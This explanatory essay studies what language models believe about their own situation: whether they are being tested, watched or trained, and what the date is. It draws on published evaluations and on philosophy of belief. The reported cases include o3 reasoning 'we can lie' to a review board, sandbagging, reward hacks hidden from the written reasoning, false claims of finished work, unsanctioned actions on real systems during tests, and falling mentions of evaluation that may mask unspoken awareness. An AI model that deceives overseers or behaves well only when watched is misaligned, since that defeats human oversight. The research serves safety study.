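# Attributing beliefs to language models whose self-knowledge is uneven

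## Background: what a model can know about its own situation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models into chatbots and into agents, which can also run programs, search the web and send messages. Researchers who test how the models behave often report that a model believed something, such as that it was in a test, that nobody was watching, or that the year was 2024. A claim like this, made to explain or predict what a system does, is called a belief ascription. It is hard to know when such a claim is right, partly because models know some things about their own circumstances and get others badly wrong.

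In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, about the US vice president hosting an episode of a talk show from the White House. This had happened, and the model's web search found news of it. But in its written reasoning, which the user copied into *Gemini's hypothetical present*, the model dismissed the search results as "almost certainly simulated". It also treated the date given in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as a sign of a test, writing "It appears I'm being tested". The user's impression was that Gemini assumes by default that the year is 2024. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* had described much the same habit when the model was released in November 2025.

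The model was more or less right that it was being tested. The user was trying out questions for a post about this habit, which made the exchange a casual test of how Gemini handles recent news. But the model was right for a bad reason, since the news was real and the date was correct. It is unclear what the model believed about being tested. It may have believed that someone at Google was going to grade the answer, or only that the news was made up. It may also have believed nothing much, since "I'm being tested" could be a phrase that tends to follow surprising dates and has no effect on what the model does next.

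Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, encountered the reverse case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the true date, September 17, 2025, but the scenario was set in August 2026. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* reports that the model noticed the conflict, inferred that it was in a simulation and began to question other details. Both models decided that things were not as they seemed. GPT-5-mini reached that conclusion because it had the right date and the other model because it had the wrong one, so a reader could not tell from the conclusion alone whether a model was right about the date.

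### How developers make, test and use a model

The beliefs at issue are mostly about the stages a model goes through, the first of which is pretraining. The developer takes a network with random weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input) and has it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The collection for Gemini 3 Pro included web documents, code, images, audio and video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Collections like this also contain much writing about language models, including papers that describe safety tests. The resulting base model has therefore learned a lot about how companies build and test systems like it, up to the data's cutoff date.

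Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or a second model trained to predict what people prefer. Researchers call one attempt an episode, and the word can also mean a single test run or conversation.

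Most recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Remarks like "I'm being tested" usually appear there, so it matters how developers train this reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one method. The company fine-tuned the model on reasoning that other models had written, penalised long reasoning, and, with minor exceptions, computed all other rewards without looking at the reasoning. The last step is meant to avoid teaching the model to reason in ways that merely look good, but nothing in the method rewards the reasoning for accurately reporting what the model believes.

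Testing normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure whether it behaves well when it has a chance to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe how they build the second kind. One model, the evaluator, writes the tested model's instructions, simulates the output of its tools and plays the human user. The tested model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, working on safety research that it could quietly sabotage. If it refuses or remarks that this looks like a test, the evaluator can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

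The next phase is deployment, in which the developer's staff or customers use the model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumed separate training and deployment phases "for the sake of simplicity". Most discussion relies on the same simplification.

Each stage of training can affect what a model seems to believe in its own way, including what year it seems to think it is. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested this in two ways. First, they gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year at which a present or future verb became more likely than a past one. Across 13 base models, this year fell within about ten months of the pretraining cutoff on average. Second, they asked models what year it was. Two small open models gave scattered answers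 before fine-tuning, averaging between 2011 and 2016 depending on the model and the stage, and answered 2023 every time afterwards.

Naming another year in the prompt changed the year that models stated in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. A model can repeat a date it has just read while its verb tenses still fit the year its training data ended. These models were much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, so the result may not apply to it, but the result is consistent with a model that sees "February 2026" in its prompt and treats the news as hypothetical.

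### Monitoring, training and real use

A report that a model "knew it was being evaluated" can mean three things, each of which can be true without the other two. The model may have believed that it was being monitored, meaning that a person or program was checking the episode and could notice misconduct. It may have believed that the developer would train on the episode and so change its weights. Or it may have believed that the episode was not real use, meaning that it was not working for somebody who wanted the result for its own sake.

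| Situation | Monitored? | Changes the weights? | Real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test before release; researchers read the transcript | Yes | No | No |
| Training on arithmetic; a script checks only the final number | No | Yes | No |
| Downloaded model running on a user's own computer | No | No | Yes |
| Work for the developer's staff; a monitor reads every action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Customer conversations that nobody reviews but the developer trains on | No | Yes | Yes |

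The mixed rows are plausible. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that developers already monitor their own staff's use of models and increasingly build tests from records of real work, and that transcripts from deployment could be used in training, even to train the model that produced them.

Which proposition a model acts on matters in practice. A model that behaves well only when it believes someone is monitoring it may misbehave for a customer with strict data-storage rules, because it expects nobody to keep a log. This is the case that worries Schoen and Nitishinskaya. Another model might behave well only when it expects the episode to change its weights. If it knows that ordinary safety tests don't change them, it will misbehave in those tests too, and testers will have a fair chance of catching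 it. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use is the worst of the three for testers, because its test results will look fine.

Models do not seem to make these distinctions neatly. In one transcript, a version of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training speculated about how "the evaluation" might classify its answer, and then about what "the training environment" might check for. After reading many such transcripts, the OpenAI researchers found it hard to answer simple questions such as whether the model thought it was in training. They preferred the term "metagaming", which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. A model can do this without a settled view of what stage it is in.

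They also tried steering the model towards "test" or "deployment" by adding a direction to its activations (its internal numbers) while it ran. The model behaved better in some scenarios and worse in others, and in a few cases steering either way removed the misbehaviour. They took this as a sign that test-versus-deployment was the wrong concept for that model. A poorly chosen direction could have produced the same mixed results, so this is weak evidence at best.

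A model that correctly believes it is being tested may still not know whether its actions can affect real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude, the company's model, had been told that it was in a simulation but was connected to the open internet and reached real systems. In a separate UK test, covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and in nine of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A model may also recognise that a scenario is artificial without knowing its purpose. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini often took staged ethical dilemmas for puzzles and acted unethically more often in those runs,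 though the researchers had no direct evidence that this interpretation caused the behaviour.

### Situational awareness and self-locating belief

Situational awareness is the usual name for a model's grasp of all this. Ngo and colleagues take the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used it for the skill of working out which general knowledge applies to oneself and one's context, and using that knowledge to choose actions. Behavioural tests can measure this skill, and Ngo and colleagues warn against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

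In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, if it can recognise which of those stages it is in now, and if this knowledge is self-locating. They add that two stages may be identical from the model's side, and that the definition does not require a model to tell them apart in that case, since no model could.

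Their example for the last part is Brad Pitt with amnesia. He wakes up not knowing who he is and reads a newspaper article about an actor called Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt. If the article says that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he knows that too, but he looks for the medicine only once it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt.

He lacked a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. A model could recite every published detail of how the UK institute builds its tests, but that would be general knowledge, which any reader of the paper can have. The belief "This user is one of the simulated ones, and I am the model under test" is self-locating. The same distinction applies to dates. It is general knowledge that Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, but the belief that it is now later than November 2025 is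 self-locating. Gemini had trouble with this sort of belief.

Models can at least draw this distinction when asked. When the blogger sphelps asked GPT 5.5 about this in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when prompted to reason anthropically*, the model separated inferences that anyone with the transcript could make from those that depended on its being the one in the conversation. It put the stated date in the first group. The sorting is philosophically competent, but a model can sort its beliefs by type and still have the wrong beliefs.

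Berglund and colleagues tested a simplified version of whether a model could pass a test by using what it had read about it. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented chatbots, for instance that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German and without allowing chain of thought. Models failed after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data included many paraphrases of each description, they had some success at acting on a single fact, though not for every chatbot, and partial success at combining two. Larger models did better. So models can act on something they have only read about, but here the prompt told them which assistant to play, which Brad Pitt had to work out for himself.

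Even strong models can find it hard to tell whether they are being tested if the evidence is thin. Souly and colleagues took records of their own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, and had their test software simulate the same tasks. The best model could tell which of two transcripts came from a test 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to pick out, presumably because the tasks themselves look suspicious. A model that can identify a test when asked may also never raise the possibility itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so unprompted in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it is "verbalised" when the model mentions it unprompted.

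Some writers rank these abilities. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) lists five levels, from lowest to highest: recognising that one is an AI, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. Such a ranking can mislead, because it suggests that a model at a high level has all the abilities below it. The o3 transcripts look like a counterexample, since the model reasoned in detail about rewards and graders but confused testing with training. A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted and objects that studies lump together memorisation, calibration, consistent behaviour and genuine self-modelling. For example, a model may recognise a famous benchmark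 only because it has memorised it.

### Scheming

Safety researchers care about these beliefs mainly because a model might scheme. Google DeepMind defines scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives", that is, pursuing aims the developer did not intend and hiding them.

That definition already assumes that the model has beliefs. A model cannot set out to hide something unless it has some view of who might be looking and what they would see. Acting strategically means choosing an action because of its expected effects. Berglund and colleagues describe the standard case, a model that behaves perfectly in a safety test while planning to switch afterwards. Such a model must believe that it is being tested, expect that passing will lead to deployment, and expect to be able to tell when the test is over. Without those beliefs, it is just a model that behaved well on one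 occasion and badly on another, which could have many explanations.

The cybersecurity incidents show why it matters what an agent believes about its situation. If an agent attacks a company's computers because it believes they are part of a simulation, it has made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one. If it knows they are real and conceals the attack, it may be scheming. Anthropic attributed its own incidents mostly to a faulty test set-up, but *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* argues that a steady tendency to form convenient false beliefs, and to do serious harm because of them, should count as an alignment failure even when the mistake is honest. That seems right, but it broadens the definition of alignment failure, not of scheming. Applying it also requires first establishing what the agent believed.

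Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has beliefs about its own situation. Ngo and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, dropped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. A scheming model would behave the same way, yet hardly anyone would say that the organisms believed they were being watched. Anyone who says that a language model believes this needs to explain what the model has that the organisms lacked, and philosophers disagree about what that would have to be.

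## How models' knowledge of their situation is uneven

Language models seem to have some knowledge of their situation that the digital organisms lacked, but it is uneven. A model can be right that it is being tested but wrong about who is testing it. It can identify a test when a researcher asks but never mention it unprompted. Any theory of what models believe has to explain such cases.

### Right about one matter, wrong about a related one

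Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with the date is the best-known case. On the day Google released the model, a blogger asked it to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model treated this date as being in the future. Its reasoning, which Google shows to users in lightly summarised form, described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, as made up. In another chat, the blogger had the model look up recent news and then asked whether it was in an evaluation, and in its reasoning it denied that Gemini 3 existed.

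The model's mistake in deciding that the newsletter was fiction was hard to see from outside, because it set out to edit the text for "flow, clarity, and internal consistency", roughly as it would have done with nonfiction. Although the model would not accept the date given in its own instructions, it could reliably recite the canary string of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions. A canary string is a unique code that test makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. The blogger inferred that Google had probably trained the model on a lot of benchmark material.

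The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had run into the same problem a day earlier, during early access to the model. It had training data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection, and according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* it accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock". In the February 2026 chat about the vice president, by contrast, the model concluded that somebody had simulated the search results.

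An older version, Gemini 2.5, had the same trouble. In a post titled *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes a remark in the model's reasoning that some dates in 2025 were "far in the future", probably because the clock on the user's machine was wrong. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for "a complete error" but still said that April 3, 2025 was "only about a year from now".

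These are anecdotes, and people tend to post the unusual cases. They show that the error happens and takes several forms, but not how often a typical user would run into it.

A model can also be quick to say that an environment looks artificial but poor at finding out how that environment works. In transcripts that Google DeepMind published with its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model readily noticed artificial surroundings. When a prompt told it to edit its own configuration file, it wrote that this was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". When its calculator gave wrong answers, it reasoned that "usually in these environments" one sticks with the tool, because a later check might expect the tool's output. Yet an agent built on a similar earlier version solved only three of 11 challenges that measure whether a model can work out facts about its own set-up and use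 them. In one of these, the model has to notice that a setting limits how much it can write at a time, then change that setting to finish the task.

GPT-5 could also be right that it was being tested but apparently wrong about who was testing it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, noted that the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was in an evaluation but credited the evaluation to others, such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, who quote METR's remark, are unsure that this is a factual error, because the model seems to write "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the scenarios they studied, the word came up more often than even "OpenAI", sometimes while the model was recalling "similar tasks" that it may have made up. If "Redwood" means something like "safety testers"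 in these transcripts, the guess was right and only the wording was strange. A researcher who reports that GPT-5 believed Redwood was testing it assumes that the word refers to the organisation.

Even recognizing a test takes different forms, and a model can have one without the other. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B on many sets of prompts. A second model read Qwen's reasoning and separately counted remarks about an intention to evaluate Qwen and remarks about the prompt looking like a test question.

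| Prompts | Remarks on an intention to evaluate | Remarks on a test question |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 1.5% | 44.5% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak version (harmful requests in disguise) | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations with a chatbot) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

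When given exam questions, the model remarked that they were test questions but almost never considered that somebody was evaluating it. The pattern was reversed for harmful requests. The model also suspected an evaluation more often in real users' conversations than in AgentHarm, which is a test. Some of that suspicion may have been justified, because people try tricks on chatbots to see what they can get away with, which is a kind of test.

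### Talk of graders without a settled view

In most of these cases it is fairly clear what the model got wrong, but this is hard to say about the reasoning in OpenAI's metagaming study. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took versions of o3 from successive points in reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before OpenAI had given it any safety training. They ran these versions on alignment scenarios from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and on hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally. They measured how often the chain of thought showed awareness of being in an alignment test, and how often it showed metagaming of any kind.

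During this training, the share of alignment runs in which the model voiced awareness of an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not simply learned to call every task an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both sets. The researchers saw similar increases in more recent training runs.

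Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the rise in metagaming. In a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model has to record readings that break a limit and is under pressure to fake them, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. OpenAI also checked whether the model had become better at spotting tests by showing it transcripts and asking which were real and which were evaluations. Its performance did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training. The researchers suggest that the model became more inclined to raise the subject, while its ability to tell a test from real use may not have changed.

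In a scenario called Sandbagging QA, the model answers questions and learns that a high score will keep it from being deployed, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In a second version, a low score will keep it from being deployed. OpenAI told the model in both versions that it was in an evaluation, so it had the same information about being tested. The researchers tried many definitions of "eval awareness", and the measured rate rose significantly over training only in the version that rewarded failure. The measured rate therefore depends on what the model stands to gain from thinking about the test as well as on what it knows.

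The model used other words as loosely as it used "evaluation" and "training". It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training. Later they became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever or whatever was checking the answer. The researchers found the pattern only by reading a lot of transcripts themselves. A search for words like "test" would have missed much of it, and a search for "scoreboard" would have found the word used with different meanings at different points in the same training run.

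Some of this reasoning is about being watched, and the model wrote it in text that OpenAI reads. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey about what powers it should have in a later deployment, then must give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board" that will reject anything too power-seeking. "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie," the model wrote in one run. It then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers. Although it had thought of a hidden check on its surveys, it wrote down its willingness to lie where its developer could see it. In Sandbagging QA, where the instructions ruled out using code for intermediate steps, the model described its reasoning channel as "internal" and then decided not to run code there because "they will see".

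The transcripts are consistent with three explanations. The model may not have known that anyone reads its reasoning. It may have known this as a general fact about OpenAI's models but failed to apply it. Or it may have had no practical way to think the matter through except by writing.

A model that reasons a great deal about oversight can still fail a simple question about it. OpenAI gives an example from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves. The model answered incorrectly when asked whether a prompt was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour.

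Metagaming also occurs outside tests, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures don't show which product has more metagaming, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts turns. Both also leave out any cases the first round of flagging missed.

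In all the confirmed cases, the models showed no awareness that they were deployed, even though they were working for real users or OpenAI's own staff while they reasoned about graders or oversight. A model can therefore be deployed, think about how somebody will judge its work, and still not recognise that it is deployed. The cases don't show that models never recognise real use, because the reviewers looked only at conversations flagged for metagaming, and a model that correctly took its user to be real would have little reason to say so.

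### Recognised when asked, seldom mentioned

o3 began to mention being tested more often, but it did not get better at identifying tests when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which spent three working days testing an early version in scenarios that gave it a chance to sabotage safety research. The institute compared how often each model brought up being evaluated with how well it could identify an evaluation when asked. It later confirmed that the findings seemed to hold for the final model as well.

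| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unasked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| When asked, recognised a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| When asked, picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, unprompted mentions of being tested fell by almost four fifths, while recognition of tests when asked more than tripled. Anyone relying on the mentions alone would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

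The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates how much better the model got at telling tests from real use. A model that becomes more willing to call any conversation a test will catch more tests even if it is no better at telling the two apart, and the summary does not give the rate at which each model mistook real conversations for tests. Asking the model which of two conversations is the test removes this problem, and on that measure the gain was eight percentage points. The two measures also rank Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differently, with Sonnet 4.5 worse at choosing between two conversations but slightly better at recognising a test from a single one.

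As a rough calculation, suppose that each transcript arouses some amount of suspicion in the model, that the amounts follow bell curves of equal width for tests and for real conversations, and that the model labels a transcript a test when the suspicion passes a threshold. With an unchanged threshold, the improvement from 72% to 80% on pairs would have raised recognition of single tests from 12.5% to about 22%. A lower threshold would then account for the rest of the rise. The 22% figure is uncertain because the calculation assumes that both measures drew on similar conversations. Even so, Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests on both measures while mentioning them much less.

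Anthropic concluded that the model is good at distinguishing tests from deployment but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". "Forthright" suggests that the model has the thought but does not disclose it. The company had separate evidence of unspoken awareness from the model's activations, but the institute's comparison does not establish it. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking a model changes its input, and that its answer to a later question does not reveal whether it had recognised the test during the task. A person who reads a letter quickly may notice nothing odd, then see at once that it is a fraud when a friend asks about it. Opus 4.6 may similarly have had all the clues but no occasion to put them together until it was asked.

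The low rate of mentions was also specific to the institute's scenarios. Apollo Research had access to two early versions of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and they voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. It did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it did not have time to develop. Anthropic also ran Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another across a range of situations. Opus 4.6 and other Claude models voiced awareness of being evaluated more often in those tests than other companies' models did.

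Apollo may have tested different versions than the institute did, which could explain part of the gap. A single model's rate can also change between rounds of testing. Souly and colleagues had reported 17.1% for an early version of Opus 4.5, while the later comparison has 11.0%. A figure such as the 2.3% for Opus 4.6 therefore describes one version of the model in one set of scenarios, not how often the model thinks about tests in general.

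### Falling mentions and what they leave open

A drop in mentions could still be good news, if the model has stopped thinking about graders and now behaves well for better reasons. OpenAI compared o3 just before its safety training with the version it released. In Log Falsification, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or may have learned not to write its metagaming down, and they were still working on a way to tell which.

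The same training had quite different effects in other scenarios. In one where the model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In Sandbagging QA, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Safety training did not generally stop the model from mentioning the subject, so its near-total silence in Log Falsification needs an explanation specific to that scenario or others like it.

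Google has described a training run in which a model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run more fully, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

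If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The use of suspicious words fell much faster than that, so someone who tracked the problem by counting them would have reported a large improvement during a run in which the problem got worse. At the end, though, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks.

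Google also looked at a comparable run after it had stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The comparison is limited evidence, because the run was small and Google did not use it for any model it released.

Models may stay silent about tests even without training pressure of this kind. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A high score shows that the model has this ability, but not that it uses it to keep quiet about tests when nobody has asked it to.

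The question keeps coming up because developers still report voiced awareness as a headline measure. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues observed that the rate falls from one release to the next in recent system cards from leading developers. They argue that the rate would fall whether a model recognised fewer tests or recognised as many but no longer said so. Google's run shows that the second explanation is a real possibility for reward hacking. That run did not measure awareness of tests, and penalising one kind of remark need not suppress another, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the system cards has a similar cause.

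## What makes a belief ascription true

To find out whether a model that rarely mentions tests still recognises them, we need evidence and a view on what it would mean for the model to believe it was in a test without saying so. Philosophers' three main theories of belief imply different answers to that second question.

A simplified version of what the UK AI Security Institute found with Claude Opus 4.6 shows the differences. Suppose that a model does maintenance work for an online shop that exists only inside a test. A simulated user asks it to clear out old customer records. The model makes a backup, warns that some customers may lose their order history and waits for approval, just as it does for real shops. It never mentions a test, even in its chain of thought. Later in the same conversation, a researcher asks whether the shop was real, and the model answers that it was probably part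 of a test. When asked the same question after working for a real shop, the model says that the shop was real, so its answers do distinguish test shops from real ones. While it was making the backup, did the model believe that it was in a test?

### The beliefs that best explain behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain what it does. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. An interpreter assumes that the system is roughly rational, meaning that it acts in ways that would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. The interpreter then looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of the system's behaviour. On this view, if a set of beliefs and desires explains the behaviour well, the system has them, and there is no further question about whether it really does.

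A lot depends on what "explains well" means. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives three criteria. The explanation should make accurate predictions, make them in a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently, and make them easy to work out. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has almost no predictive power, because nobody can say in advance when an apple will want this. Attributing beliefs to the digital organisms that behaved well only while being evaluated seems to fail for a similar reason. A one-line rule, that they drop a certain behaviour in the test environment, predicts as much about them as the belief "I am being watched" would.

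Language models are harder to predict if we don't attribute beliefs to them. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking what else is true of Lu. The model might reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its training data and weights completely explain this reply, but nobody could use them to predict the next one. Assuming the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history makes prediction much easier.

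An interpreter of the shop case has two obvious hypotheses. The first is that the model believed the shop was real and wanted to protect the customers. This predicts the backup, the warning and the silence, but not the later answer, unless the researcher's question changed the model's mind. The second is that the model believed it was in a test and wanted to do well. This predicts everything if the model also assumed that the testers wanted careful work and it saw nothing to gain from mentioning the test.

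The second hypothesis fits better, but only because the interpreter has chosen a convenient desire to go with the belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. Almost any behaviour will fit almost any belief if the interpreter can choose the desire afterwards. Lederman and Mahowald's second criterion, that a good explanation must also work in new circumstances, helps here. Researchers could tell the model that anyone testing it will grade only speed. A model that believed it was in a test and wanted a good grade should then skip the backup. If the model still makes the backup, the hypothesis that it took the shop to be real becomes more plausible.

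There may be no single set of beliefs that predicts the model's behaviour well. Suppose it makes the backup whatever the testers say they will reward, but still calls the shop a test whenever anyone asks. Interpretationists can accept some behaviour that beliefs don't predict. People shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and biology explains these things better than beliefs do, but people still have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say there is a limit. If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about Lu, at some point the hypothesis that it had beliefs about Lu would no longer explain its behaviour well. If it did this on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. By that standard, the model in the shop might have no belief about whether the shop is real but many beliefs about where the records are. An interpreter who rejects that conclusion can say instead that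 the model has different beliefs in different circumstances, which is the idea behind theories of fragmented belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, since a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so a session about chess need not agree with a session about poetry. This doesn't help with the shop, because the work and the question came in the same conversation. The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. In that case, the model in the shop may have known about the test from the start and played along. That could be right, but the goal of pleasing the user is loose enough to fit nearly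 any behaviour, so this explanation needs the same kind of check in new circumstances.

Agents offer better evidence of belief than chatbots. A coding agent breaks a goal into steps, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail. We naturally explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the point but note that the agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and that training may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They conclude that the question is open.

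### Believing as a pattern of dispositions

Interpretationists look for the set of beliefs that makes the best sense of a system as a whole. Dispositionalists ask only whether the system tends to act and react in the ways typical of someone with the belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the most developed version of this view in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). On his account, every belief has a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of tendencies that people associate with it. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to look there when they want a beer, to feel surprised if there is none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. The stereotype thus includes tendencies to have certain experiences and draw certain conclusions, as well as to behave in certain ways. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Having the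 belief just means matching enough of the stereotype in the respects that matter.

A person may match only part of the stereotype for a belief, and then it may be wrong to say either that they believe it or that they don't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route, but he drives towards the closed bridge on each of the next two mornings. For Schwitzgebel, Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, much as a man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. A simple yes or no may be enough for some purposes, but an accurate account would describe when Ben acts as though the bridge is closed and when he doesn't.

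Other philosophers prefer a definite answer about people like Ben. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler go by considered judgment, and on their view Ben believes the bridge is closed and drives towards it out of habit. The model in the shop would then have believed it was in a test, and its caution would have been a habit left over from training. David Hunter goes by conduct, which would mean the model believed the shop was real. One could also say that Ben switches between the two beliefs or holds both at once.

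The case for siding with considered judgment is weaker for a model than for a person. Ben's judgment about the bridge came from reflection, while his driving is automatic. The model did most of its reasoning during the work, where the possibility of a test never came up, and its answer to the researcher may have been a single quick sentence. If either counts as considered, it is probably the work.

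Schwitzgebel also adapts the theory to language models in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025). He lists five conditions for a thinner kind of belief, which he marks with an asterisk because it does not require consciousness. These conditions apply to the shop as follows.

| The model should | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Say that it is in a test when asked directly | Yes |
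| Often say so when it matters to something else it is writing | No, since it warned about customers without mentioning that they might not exist |
| Rarely deny it, or deny what plainly follows from it | No, since it implied that real customers could lose something |
| Draw conclusions from it when they matter | No, since it waited for approval to protect people who did not exist |
| Keep these tendencies unless new evidence turns up | Unclear |

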